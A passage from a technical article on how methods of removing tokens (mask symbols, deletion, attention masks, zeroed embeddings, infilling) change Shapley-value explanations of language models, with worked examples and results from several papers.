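Many generative models have no mask token, so tools often use an ellipsis ("...") instead. The ellipsis is common in the models' training data, but as punctuation that suggests hesitation or an omission.

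Programs that use the padding symbol [PAD] normally also supply an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions the model may read, and give padding a zero. The effect of replacing a word with [PAD] can therefore depend on whether the code gives that position a zero. In SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, a demonstration with an emotion classifier, the program gives every [PAD] a zero, wherever it appears. A program that gives zeros only to padding at the end would let the model read a [PAD] in the middle of a sentence, where one rarely or never appeared in training.

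### Blocking attention and zeroing the embedding

An attention mask can remove a token without any change to the text. No other position can read the blocked token, and the weights on the remaining tokens grow until they again add up to 1. Let aⱼ be the weight that some position gives to token j, Vⱼ the vector that token j supplies, and o the weighted average of these vectors. Blocking a set A of tokens, whose weights add up to M, changes the average by

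$$o'-o=\frac{1}{1-M}\sum_{j\in A}a_j\,(o-V_j)$$

*From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) uses this kind of analysis for image tokens in models that combine images with text. The change from blocking tokens depends on how much attention they received and how far their vectors lie from the average. The effect of blocking several tokens together is generally not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and supply the numbers 1, 1 and 0. Their weighted average is 0.8. Blocking only the first token lowers the average to 0.6, and blocking only the second lowers it to about 0.71, because in each case the other token still supplies a 1. Blocking both lowers it to 0.

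The formula is undefined when M is 1, so at least one token must stay unblocked. Tools usually leave special tokens unblocked, such as the marker at the start of a text.

An attention mask cannot fully remove the last token of a prompt. A generative model makes its prediction at that token's position, which keeps the token's embedding even if nothing may attend to it, because each layer adds its result to what the position already holds. Chat models partly avoid this problem because fixed formatting tokens follow the user's text. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) keeps such tokens in place when it perturbs prompts for Llama models, so they never count as players.

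Blocking can also give credit to a position whose content makes no difference. Suppose every possible first word receives half the attention and contributes a vector of zeros. Changing the first word never changes the output, so that position is a dummy of the model. But blocking it doubles the attention weight on every other position, which can change the output.

Unlike an attention mask, a zeroed embedding leaves the token's position open to attention. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies each embedding by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 has the same effect as a mask token represented by a zero vector. This needs no new vocabulary token and allows partial masking, such as multiplying by 0.25. In a simple attention layer, a zero vector has an attention score of 0, but the function that turns scores into weights still gives it a positive weight. Next to two tokens with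 scores of 1 and 2, the zeroed token receives 9% of the attention, whereas with an attention mask it would receive none.

### Putting other words in the gap

Replacing words with random ones from the vocabulary also keeps the positions intact, but each replacement adds its own meaning. One draw might put "awful" into a positive review and the next "superb", so the analyst needs to average over many draws. Drawing every word equally often gave "male" a credit of 0.50 in the hiring example.

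When absent words are replaced with words from the same positions in another text, the replacements occur as often as they do in real writing. Averaging the model's output over many such texts gives the interventional value function. Restricting the replacements narrows what the credit measures. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes replacing an absent place name with other place names. The sentence remains plausible, but the credit now measures the effect of naming this place instead of another, not the effect of naming a place at all.

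### "San Francisco" under each operation

The two-word classifier reads only the second position. It returns 1 for "Francisco", 0.3 for [MASK], and 0 for any other word or an empty position. For the table, we assume that the classifier treats a blocked position as empty and that random words come from a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Removal operation | Score with only "San" | Score with only "Francisco" | Score with neither | Credit for "San" | Credit for "Francisco" |
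|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one [MASK] per token | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| attention mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| random words | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.99998 |
| words from other texts | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |

Deletion gives half the credit to a word that the classifier never reads. When "San" is deleted, "Francisco" moves into the first position, which the classifier does not read, and the score falls to 0. Both words are needed for a score of 1, so they split the credit equally.

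Deletion gives "San" this credit because "San" keeps "Francisco" in second place. "Hello" would get the same 0.5 in "Hello Francisco", which also scores 1, so the credit has nothing to do with the link between "San" and "Francisco" in English. Under the conditional value function, "San" received 0.295 because "Francisco" often follows it. An analyst who saw only the two positive credits could easily mistake one reason for the other. This effect of position is usually smaller in real classifiers, which seldom depend so rigidly on a single position, but any model that uses word order can show it.

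The 0.7 under [MASK] also has a weakness, because it depends on the classifier's arbitrary score for the mask token. If that score were 0.8 instead of 0.3, "Francisco" would receive only 0.2.

### SHAP's text masker

In the SHAP software, a component called a masker turns each coalition into an input for the model. According to the documentation, the text masker replaces absent tokens with the tokenizer's own mask token, or with "..." if the tokenizer has none, unless the user specifies another replacement. An option replaces a run of consecutive absent tokens with a single symbol. By default, the masker returns an edited string, which the model's tokenizer then splits again. The documentation also notes that the masker returns a single sample, so "there is no expectation averaging".

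SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* shows how much these settings matter, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The log-odds of a positive review are 5.16 for "I like this movie." When "like" and "this" are absent, the default settings produce "I [MASK] [MASK]movie." and the log-odds fall to 0.60. Replacing both words with a single "..." lowers them only to 4.22. The drop is therefore 4.56 under one setting and 0.94 under the other, which leaves the probability of a positive review at about 65% and 99%, respectively. The comparison changes both the symbol and the number of symbols, so it cannot show which matters more.

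The settings also affect the base value, which is SHAP's term for the score when everything is absent. In the sentiment demonstration, one review has a base value of −0.25 and another −0.16, because a fully masked review contains one [MASK] symbol for each of its original tokens. The emotion classifier from the earlier demonstration has a base value of −1.84 for all three of its texts, which have 4, 21 and 10 words. Its custom tokenizer has no mask token, so a single "..." presumably replaces each whole text.

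Collapsing several symbols into one moves the later tokens, as deletion does. In the two-word example, suppose the masker uses [MASK] and collapses runs. With both words absent, the input is a single [MASK] in the first position. The second position is empty, so the score is 0 instead of 0.3. "San" now adds 0.3 when it joins first, because it pushes the [MASK] into the second position, which the classifier reads. It adds nothing when it joins second. Its credit is therefore 0.15, compared with 0 without collapsing, and the credit of "Francisco" is 0.85.

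### The baseline Shapley value

With one mask token per absent token, SHAP's masker defines a baseline Shapley value, the quantity that Sundararajan and Najmi prefer. Its value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

where x′ is a fixed reference text, called the baseline, and S̄ is the set of absent tokens. For the default masker with a BERT-like model, the baseline is a row of [MASK] symbols. With collapsing, the replacement for a token depends on its neighbours, so the result only resembles a baseline value. (SHAP's usual explainer for text also groups neighbouring tokens, which changes the coalitions it evaluates but not how it masks them.)

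The default SHAP explanation of a text therefore measures the effect of each token relative to a text made of mask tokens. This differs from the quantity in the 2017 definition, and it is neither an interventional nor a conditional expectation over data. The masker never receives a collection of texts to average over, so word frequencies can influence the credits only through what the model has learned.

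If each filling comes whole from one background text, the interventional value is the average of the baseline values for all the background texts, by linearity. In the two-word example, the 99% of texts with another second word each give "Francisco" a baseline value of 1. The 1% that contain "Francisco" give it 0, because replacing the word with itself changes nothing. The average is 0.99, as before. Using a single baseline takes less compute, but the values then depend entirely on that one text.

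### A baseline written by hand

An analyst can also write a baseline for a particular text. Chen and Guo (2026) do this in *Shapley in Context* for FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial texts. FinBERT gives the probabilities that a text is positive, neutral or negative, and their score is the positive probability minus the negative one. The sentence "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" scores 0.94, and their baseline for it, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores −0.04.

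The players are three phrases. An empty string replaces "strong", "financial statement" replaces "earnings", and "for this year" replaces "for this quarter". The credits are:

| Phrase in the text | Phrase in the baseline | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| "strong" | nothing | 0.95 |
| "earnings" | "financial statement" | 0.05 |
| "for this quarter" | "for this year" | −0.02 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.98, the difference between the two sentences' scores. "The company reported" appears in both sentences, so it gets no credit with this baseline, whether or not FinBERT uses those words. The baseline also replaces "strong" with an empty string, which deletes the word instead of filling its place, so the later words move to earlier positions.

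A different baseline would change what the Shapley values measure. Suppose the baseline is "The company reported weak earnings for this quarter" and FinBERT scores it at −0.90. "Earnings" and "for this quarter" would receive zero because they match the baseline, and "strong" would receive the whole difference of 1.84. If "solid" replaced "weak" and the sentence scored 0.90, "strong" would receive only 0.04. All of these results could be correct, because they measure the effect of "strong" compared with different alternatives, namely no adjective, "weak" and "solid".

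The choice is harder to defend when comparing words with different replacements. For a sentence about Tesla, Chen and Guo replace "gross margin" with "figure" and "earnings" with "item", and find credits of 0.12 and 0.04. They conclude that gross margin matters more than earnings for Tesla and attribute this to the company's rapid growth. But part of the gap may come from the difference between "figure" and "item". Swapping the two replacements would be a simple check.

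### The case for baseline values

Chen and Guo choose baseline values because the resulting credits behave as financial knowledge suggests they should. If replacing the baseline word with "strong" never lowers the score in any context, "strong" cannot receive negative credit. If "strong" also scores at least as high as "stable" in every context, it must receive at least as much credit in the same sentence. Replacing "strong" with "stable" gives the sentence a score of 0.87 and lowers the adjective's credit from 0.95 to 0.57. The credit for "earnings" rises from 0.05 to 0.34, which Chen and Guo attribute to "stable" being vague on its own.

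These guarantees hold because every marginal contribution compares two inputs that differ only in the word being credited. If none of a word's marginal contributions is negative, their average isn't either. Chen and Guo prove similar results for comparing two words in one sentence and for comparing the same word under two models. They also show that no such guarantee exists for different words under different models, so an analyst can't use these credits to decide whether "gross margin" matters more to one model than "earnings" does to another.

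They reject Integrated Gradients, a method based on the model's derivatives, because it requires continuous inputs and words are discrete. They rely on Sundararajan and Najmi for the comparison with other Shapley methods. Their argument gives little reason to prefer one baseline to an average of many, since the same inequalities still hold after averaging if they hold for every background text. It is a stronger argument against conditional values, where adding a word also changes the expected words around it.

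The guarantees also depend on conditions that language often breaks. "Strong" raises the score of "earnings" but might lower that of "headwinds". Chen and Guo's example of sorting companies by industry shows how much the context matters. They explain the probability that a classifier assigns to "technology" for a short description of a lending company, and use empty strings as the baseline:

| Description | Probability of "technology" |
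|---|---|
| "a leading marketplace" | 0.24 |
| "a leading AI marketplace" | 0.82 |
| "a leading lending marketplace" | 0.05 |
| "a leading AI lending marketplace" | 0.56 |

"AI" adds 0.58 without "lending" and 0.51 with it, for an average effect of about 0.55. "Lending" subtracts 0.19 without "AI" and 0.26 with it, for an average effect of about −0.22. Each word's effect has the same sign in both contexts, so the signs of the credits are easy to interpret. Every edited description also reads as normal English, which is much harder to achieve with the thousands of coalitions of a long review.

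### Models that generate text

Most generative models have no mask token, so their users must choose another removal rule. For GPT-2, SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* uses "..." with collapsing. It explains the next word after "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a". For the continuation "cave", the log-odds rise from −12.57 with the whole prompt masked to −2.91 with the full prompt. The final "a" receives 4.80 and the "in" before it receives 2.87, which together make up almost four fifths of the increase. The two pieces of "unicorns" receive only 1.20.

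This ranking makes sense for that baseline, because a noun such as "cave" fits well after "living in a" but poorly after an ellipsis. If "the" replaced the final "a", a noun would still fit, and "a" would probably receive much less credit. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted "cave" instead of "forest" would learn more from a baseline that keeps the grammar intact, or from explaining the difference between the scores for "cave" and "forest".

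*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes parts of the prompt. It scores each shortened prompt as Naudot and colleagues do, by how similar the model's answer is to its answer to the full prompt. To compare two answers, it turns each into a list of word counts, giving rare words more weight, and measures the angle between the lists. The method needs only the model's written answers, so it also works for closed models.

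TokenSHAP also averages differently from Shapley's formula. It computes a token's credit as the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain the token minus the average over those that don't, then rescales the credits. If the sample contained every coalition, this difference would be the Banzhaf value from game theory, which weights all coalitions equally. With three tokens, four coalitions lack a given token. Shapley's formula weights them by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, while Banzhaf's weights each by 1/4. Banzhaf values need not add up to v(N) − v(∅). A difference between the results of TokenSHAP and SHAP's own software can therefore come from the removal rule, the output score or the averaging.

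*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost et al., 2023) replaces absent tokens with the padding token, which keeps the other tokens in place. The method explains answers to questions about long documents. Because nobody can list every possible answer in advance, it uses a rule from voting theory that treats input tokens as voters. A token receives credit for an answer when adding the token raises that answer's probability, and the method ignores decreases.

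The "not good" example from the start shows the effect of ignoring decreases. "Good" raised the probability of a positive review by 0.4 when it joined first and lowered it by 0.2 when it joined second. Under the voting rule, its credit for "positive" is 0.2 instead of 0.1. "Not" only ever lowered that probability, so it receives zero for "positive" instead of −0.4, and 0.4 for "negative". The credits for "positive" now add up to 0.2, although the full phrase lowered the probability by 0.3. Readers have to look at a word's credits for all the answers to see what it did.

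### The output score as a further choice

Even with a fixed masker, the explanation depends on which number the model returns. In one review from SHAP's sentiment demonstration, "Worth" has the credit with the largest magnitude (+0.164) when the output is the probability of a positive review. When the output is the log-odds, "but" has the largest (−1.74), ahead of "Worth" (+1.25). SHAP recommends log-odds because probabilities are not additive. However, completeness makes the credits add up on either scale, so log-odds are preferable only if they suit the question better.

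For generated text, the analyst also chooses which part of the output to explain. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* uses the input "I know many people who are Russian." and the fixed continuation "They love their vodka!". "Russian" receives a SHAP value of 2.65 for the word "vodka" but −0.49 for "They", and its values sum to 2.23 over all five output tokens. This total would suit a question about the whole continuation, while the 2.65 isolates the effect on the stereotyped word.

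If a model returns only text, the analyst has to build a score from it. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* explains the first word, "New", in a model's summary of an article about Welsh rugby. When the score is the summarising model's own log-odds, a phrase about the new chairman "succeeding deposed David Pickering" receives the most credit, at 1.06. When only the model's output text is used and a text-similarity model estimates the log-odds, that phrase receives 0.26. The most credit, 0.33, then goes to a sentence about players who had joined a Paris club, whose parts received a total of about 0.01 in the first run. The demonstration also switches from the default mask token to a collapsed "..." between the two runs, so some of the change may come from the masker.

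A simpler score for a closed model is whether its most likely next token stays the same. Mindful Modeler notes that this makes explanations much rougher. If removing a word cuts the top token's probability from 90% to 55%, that token is still the most likely, so the score doesn't change.

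## How models respond to masked text they were not trained on

Most removal operations give a language model off-distribution inputs, texts unlike any in its training data. A credit can then depend on an arbitrary score for such a text, as it did for "Francisco" under [MASK]. Researchers disagree about what such a credit measures, partly because "the model" can mean two things.

"The model" can mean the function as it stands. A trained network returns a score for every sequence of tokens, including nonsense, and its score for "San [MASK]" is as much a fact about it as its score for "San Francisco". But people often use "the model" to mean what the network learned from its data. Suppose an engineer trains the same classifier twice with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The two networks could agree on every real text and still return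 0.3 and 0.8 for [MASK]. Each network's explanation would be correct about its own function, but the difference between the explanations would come from chance.

### The argument about seeds and priors

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't think an older objection to masking works against explanations of a single trained model. The objection is that if a model does worse on masked text, we can't tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. For a single trained model, they see no ambiguity, since changing the tokens changed the output. Asking what the model would have done if masked text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

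Their own argument concerns what readers take an explanation to mean. Its steps are:

1. People who hear that a word was important to a prediction expect to learn how the model has learned to treat that word as evidence.
2. An explanation meets this expectation only if it reflects what training on the data did to the model, and not accidents of how someone built it.
3. Explanation methods rely on the model's scores for texts with tokens removed, and these texts usually contain something the model never saw in training, such as a mask token.
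4. The data cannot settle the score for something the model never saw. That score depends largely on the random seed, on training settings, and on the model prior, meaning the tendencies a network has before it sees the data.
5. The explanation therefore conveys a different kind of information from the kind its readers expect.

Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the word always leaves a lone [MASK], which never appears in the dictionary, and every explanation compares the word's score with the score of that input. Suppose "decent" scores 0.65 and the lone [MASK] scores 0.5 with one random seed and 0.8 with another. The Shapley value of "decent" is +0.15 with the first seed and −0.15 with the second.

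The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because [MASK] appeared constantly in BERT's pre-training data. Hase and colleagues count an input as off-distribution if it lies outside the data used for the final stage of training, which here is the dictionary. BERT's internal representation of [MASK] reflects what it learned from general text, but it never learned from the dictionary how to turn that representation into a sentiment score.

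One can also accept the whole argument and still want mask-token explanations. The trained model's output on [MASK] is its own behaviour, as Hase and colleagues concede when they reject the older objection. If a company runs its classifier on documents with names blacked out, the score for a blacked-out name matters, whatever produced it. The argument depends on its first step, that readers expect an explanation to show what the model learned. It counts against anyone who reads a mask-token explanation that way, but an engineer testing the program may want to know only what it does.

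Hase and colleagues cite evidence that networks are sensitive to the random seed even on familiar inputs, but they leave the question of how much seeds and priors shape explanations to later work. Their experiment used ten seeds but measured accuracy, not Shapley values. A direct test would compute Shapley values for the same text on models trained with many seeds and compare their spread under different removal operations.

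### Five removal operations on BERT and RoBERTa

In 2021, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on two tasks, using 10,000 training examples for each. In SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. In SST-2, it classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and recorded how far accuracy fell.

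The operations were an attention mask, a mask token, deletion, a zeroed embedding, and "marginalising", which fills the gaps with words from a second model and averages the results. The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best operation by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. For BERT on SST-2, zeroing the embedding was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Surprisingly, marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best operation, even though it was the only one designed to produce ordinary text.

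Part of that gap may come from the set-up. For four of the operations, Hase and colleagues made ten differently masked copies of each text and took the majority vote of the ten predictions. Marginalising was too slow for this, so they used only one copy. With 80% of the tokens removed, one copy contains a fifth of the text, whereas ten copies together contain about 89% of it. The majority vote was therefore based on far more of the text, and the experiment can't separate this advantage from the effect of the replacement words. This makes the result weak evidence against filling gaps with plausible text, though it is still good evidence about how the other four operations rank.

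### Unfamiliar text or missing information

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a text is, because it can fall when the removed words carried needed information. Once "good" is removed from "a very good film", nobody can confidently recover the reviewer's opinion, however natural the remaining text looks. Hase and colleagues control for this by removing the same tokens under each operation, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to the operation.

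Masking methods leave different information behind, so a difference in accuracy between them doesn't necessarily show that the model handles one kind of masked text worse. Deletion hides where words were removed, while mask tokens mark the positions. Replacement words can add false evidence. For example, if a second model completes "The film was" with "awful" in a positive review, the classifier reads an ordinary sentence and correctly calls it negative, but this counts as an error because the original review was positive.

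Another test is to mask the whole text. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out that a fully masked text contains no information except its length. A model that copes with mask tokens should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, which missing information can't explain. Madsen and colleagues suggest this happens because pre-training masks only a small share of the tokens, and because fine-tuning on complete texts probably makes the model forget what the mask token means.

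This test covers only the empty coalition. For partly masked texts, Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the network's internal activations with those it produced on held-out examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the masked texts often tested as off-distribution. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with about 7,500 training examples, was an exception, perhaps because so little fine-tuning left intact what the model had already learned about the mask token.

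Generative models allow another measure, since they assign a probability to the text itself. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, called a text off-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small generative model from Google. One was the general instruction-following version, and the other had further training on the sentiment task. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the tokens in film-review sentences, choosing the tokens that an explanation method ranked highest. With KernelSHAP choosing, the shares of off-distribution texts were:

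| What happened to the chosen tokens | Instruction-following Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | 81.4% | 0.6% |
| symbol for an unknown word | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| mask symbol | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| attention mask | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| new words from a trained editing model | 1.7% to 6.4% | 0.7% to 0.9% |

The choice of tokens matters too. When a gradient-based method did the choosing, deletion produced only 19.9% off-distribution texts for the instruction-following model.

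For the general version of Gemma-2b, the mask symbol was among the least natural replacements. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks "green" in "He is a green hand" and treats the result as free of off-distribution effects. This assumption is common and may hold for some models, but the Gemma-2b result casts doubt on it.

The near-zero figures for the fine-tuned Gemma are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that the model has become resilient to damaged text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, which it needs to recognise odd text. If so, the fine-tuned model may just have become worse at detecting it. The near-zero figures would then be little evidence that its sentiment scores for masked text are sensible, and the RoBERTa results give reason to doubt that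 they are.

### Training on masked text

If the problem is that masked text is unfamiliar to the model, one remedy is to train the model on it. Hase and colleagues doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every example with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. They call this counterfactual training.

For BERT on SNLI, this improved accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the four operations they retested. The largest remaining gap they report was 2.2 points, between the attention mask and the zeroed embedding with 80% of tokens removed. On complete texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, on a dataset about evidence in medical trials, and accuracy did not fall on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

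Madsen and colleagues used a similar method with a wider masking range, leaving half of each batch intact and masking the other half at rates from 0% to 100%. On fully masked text, their RoBERTa models were then as accurate as always guessing the most common class, and they lost no accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two synthetic reasoning tasks.

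Training on masked text keeps the original label even when the deciding word is masked. Hase and colleagues argue that a good model will learn to give its best estimate from the evidence that remains. If the visible words usually accompany positive reviews, it should lean positive, with less confidence than before. With enough data and randomly placed masks, the best possible prediction for a masked text is the probability of the label given the visible tokens, which is what the conditional value function gives for an accurate model. Training on masked text therefore pushes an ordinary mask-token explanation towards a conditional one.

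Counterfactual training also changes which explanations look good. Hase and colleagues searched for the tokens whose removal would most reduce each model's confidence. After counterfactual training, the reduction they found with random search was smaller on every dataset, by up to 24 points. They think this search is too easy on ordinary models, because unfamiliar text can push the confidence to an extreme.

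### Missingness bias and a linear correction

Retraining is expensive, and it is impossible for someone who can use a model but not change it. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) propose adjusting the model's outputs instead. They aim to correct missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions caused by the way features are removed. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

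They measure the bias by comparing how often the model picks each class before and after masking. Let p_c be the share of complete inputs for which it picks class c, and q_c the share of masked inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\text{missingness bias}=\sum_c q_c\,\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The bias is zero if masking doesn't change how often the model picks each answer. If a model picks each of four answers equally often on complete questions, but on masked questions picks one slightly more than half the time and the other three equally often, the bias is about 0.16.

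The definition ignores individual predictions, so errors that cancel out don't count. It can also give a high bias score to a model whose predictions are reasonable. Suppose a model assigns 60% of complete texts to one class and 40% to another, in line with the true labels. On fully masked texts, its best guess is always the more common class. Always guessing that class meets the standard that Madsen and colleagues set, but it produces a missingness bias of 0.51, more than three times the value in the four-answer example. The problem is smaller in a multiple-choice exam, where no answer letter should be much more common than the others.

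The correction itself is simple. A classifier produces a list z of raw scores, called logits, one for each of its m classes, before it converts them to probabilities. Sridhar and colleagues replace z with

$$\tilde z=Wz+b$$

where W is an m × m table of weights and b a list of m constants. They fit these numbers so that the corrected output for a masked input predicts the class that the original model picked for the complete input. With four answers there are only 20 numbers to fit, and the fitting problem has no false optima in which to get stuck. They recommend a separate correction for each share of masked tokens, because the bias tends to change with that share.

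Their language experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a generative model from Meta, on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They masked between none and 90% of the words. The table gives the missingness bias under each approach, where lower is better:

| Approach | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| placeholder "UNKWORDS" for each word | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| dropping the tokens | 0.150 | 0.259 |
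| attention mask | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| retraining on masked text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| linear correction | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

The linear correction did far better than the other methods on both sets. The attention mask came second on both, but it beat the placeholder by a large margin only on MedQA. Dropping tokens helped slightly on one set and hurt on the other, which suggests that no removal operation is reliably neutral, even for the same model and kind of question.

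Retraining looks much weaker here than in the earlier experiments, but the comparison gives the correction two advantages. Sridhar and colleagues retrained a single model on texts in which each token had a 50% chance of removal, so long questions nearly always lost about half their words. They fitted a separate correction for each share of masked words, and a single correction for all shares typically did worse than retraining. They also fitted the correction to the model's predictions on complete inputs, and the measure compares results with the class frequencies of those same predictions.

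### What the bias and its correction do to Shapley values

A large missingness bias can leave a Shapley explanation's ranking of tokens unchanged. Suppose masking shifts the score by an amount that depends only on how many tokens are masked. The distorted value function is then the correct one plus a function of the coalition's size. By linearity, each token's credit is the sum of its credits from these two parts, and by symmetry, every token gets the same credit from the second part. If masking all 20 tokens of a text lowers its log-odds by 2 more than it should, each token's credit rises by 0.1. This can change the sign of a credit near zero, but the ranking changes only if the shift depends on which tokens are masked.

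Linearity also limits what a single correction can do. If the score is a logit, the corrected Shapley value of token i for class k is

$$\phi_i(\tilde z_k)=\sum_j W_{kj}\,\phi_i(z_j)$$

The constants in b drop out because they raise the score of every coalition equally, including the complete text. The corrected explanation is therefore a fixed mixture of the original explanations for the separate classes and adds no information to them. This no longer holds exactly if the score is a probability or if the correction depends on the share of masked tokens. In the second case, adding a token to a coalition may also change which correction applies, and the token receives credit for both changes.

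Most of the direct evidence that corrected explanations are better comes from outside language. Sridhar and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans, where the features ranked highest after correction preserved more of the model's confidence. For text, they show LIME explanations of OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o-mini on selected MedQA questions. In a question about the side effects of a cancer treatment, the correction gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug's toxicity. They note that experts still need to check such examples. Even if a doctor prefers the corrected explanation, GPT-4o-mini may have based its answer on words that make less medical sense.

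### Whether the explanation still concerns the original model

Retraining and correction both produce a new function. Hase et al. and Madsen et al. therefore recommend deploying the retrained model, so that the explanation describes the model in use. They object to training a second model only for evaluation, because its explanations may not apply to the model that makes the decisions. Sridhar et al. acknowledge that their correction "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they also describe the altered version as the one to deploy.

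This doesn't help someone who wants to understand a decision the original model has already made. The retrained model may reach its predictions differently, even if its accuracy is similar. Frye and colleagues' two census models, for example, agreed on almost all predictions but differed in their use of sex.

The two-word test case shows what each remedy changes. Assume that the original classifier returns 0.3 for [MASK] in the second position, as before, and that each remedy works as well as it possibly could:

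| | Original classifier | After training on masked text | After correcting the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither word | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Score with only "San" | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Score with only "Francisco" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for "San" | 0 | 0.295 | 0 |
| Credit for "Francisco" | 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.99 |

When trained on masked text, the classifier learns that "San [MASK]" stands for "San Francisco" 60% of the time. It then uses the first word whenever the second is masked, so the credits match those of the conditional value function. These credits are correct for the new classifier but would be wrong for the original, which never uses the first word.

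The correction uses only the classifier's output, which is 0.3 when the second word is masked, whatever the first word is. It can therefore reflect at most the overall frequency of "Francisco" in such texts, which is 1%. It replaces the arbitrary 0.3 with 0.01 and gives "San" no credit, which produces the interventional values. This result depends on the original classifier ignoring the first word. If a BERT-based classifier predicts the hidden word from its neighbours, that prediction will partly affect the output, and the correction could strengthen the effect.

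The two remedies therefore produce different value functions. An auditor who wants to know whether the original classifier uses a forbidden word would do better using either the corrected outputs or the original outputs with several replacement symbols. Someone who can choose which model to deploy and wants meaningful scores on incomplete text has good reason to train on masks.

The linear correction is also hard to extend to open-ended text. It needs logits, which some companies don't provide for their models. If every word in a vocabulary of 50,000 counts as a class, W has 2.5 billion entries. Sridhar and colleagues suggest simpler versions when there are many classes, such as one weight per class, which would reduce the total to 100,000 numbers.

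### Models that learned from masks

Some language models are trained on masked text. A masked diffusion language model generates text by starting from a row of mask tokens and replacing them with words over several steps, and its training texts have widely varying shares of their tokens masked. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such a model learns to treat [MASK] as "no information at this position", which makes it a sound baseline for explanations. Models that predict the next word have no equivalent, because they aren't trained to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information.

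In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) found that the mask token is not entirely neutral. They gave diffusion models short word puzzles, such as picking the adjective from three words. Each prompt contained 10 examples that revealed the rule, mixed with 40 irrelevant ones, and ended with a mask token where the answer belonged. They then added more mask tokens after the answer position and scored only the answer. The extra masks contained nothing the model needed, so they should have made no difference if the mask token were neutral.

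Adding masks lowered the accuracy of LLaDA-8B, a model trained from scratch on masks, by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the instruction-following version. Repeated dots in the same places lowered it by only 3 and 10 points, so the added length explains little of the loss. Dream-7B, which started from the weights of a next-word model, lost 6 to 8 points with about 20 masks, and dots affected it about as much. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that masks may be less central to how Dream works because of its origin.

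This experiment put a long block of masks at the end, whereas the Shapley calculation puts masks in the gaps left by absent words. Scattered masks look more like a diffusion model's training examples, so their effect may be milder. But the number of masks changes with coalition size, and the effect in LLaDA was not the harmless kind that adds the same amount to every token's attribution. Accuracy generally fell further when the prompt contained more irrelevant examples, which suggests that the masks interfered with the model's use of the remaining text. If the same happens in a Shapley calculation, a word may seem to contribute little to a small coalition because the masks around it disrupt the model.

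Further training largely removed the effect. Piskorz and colleagues trained LLaDA on the same prompt with two different numbers of masks, penalising both wrong answers and any difference between the two predictions. Penalising only wrong answers worked less well, so LLaDA evidently had to be trained specifically to ignore the number of masks. Like the other remedies, this training produces a new model. A simpler test to run before explaining an existing diffusion model is to append masks to the complete text and check whether the score changes.

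## Filling the gaps with plausible text: conditional explanations for language

Conditional values avoid inputs like "San [MASK]", but computing them for a real review requires an infilling model, a second model that replaces the absent tokens with plausible ones.

### From a coalition to complete texts

For tables of data, Olsen and colleagues describe a general recipe. For each coalition S, draw K fillings z₁, …, z_K of the absent positions from p(z | x_S) and average the model's scores:

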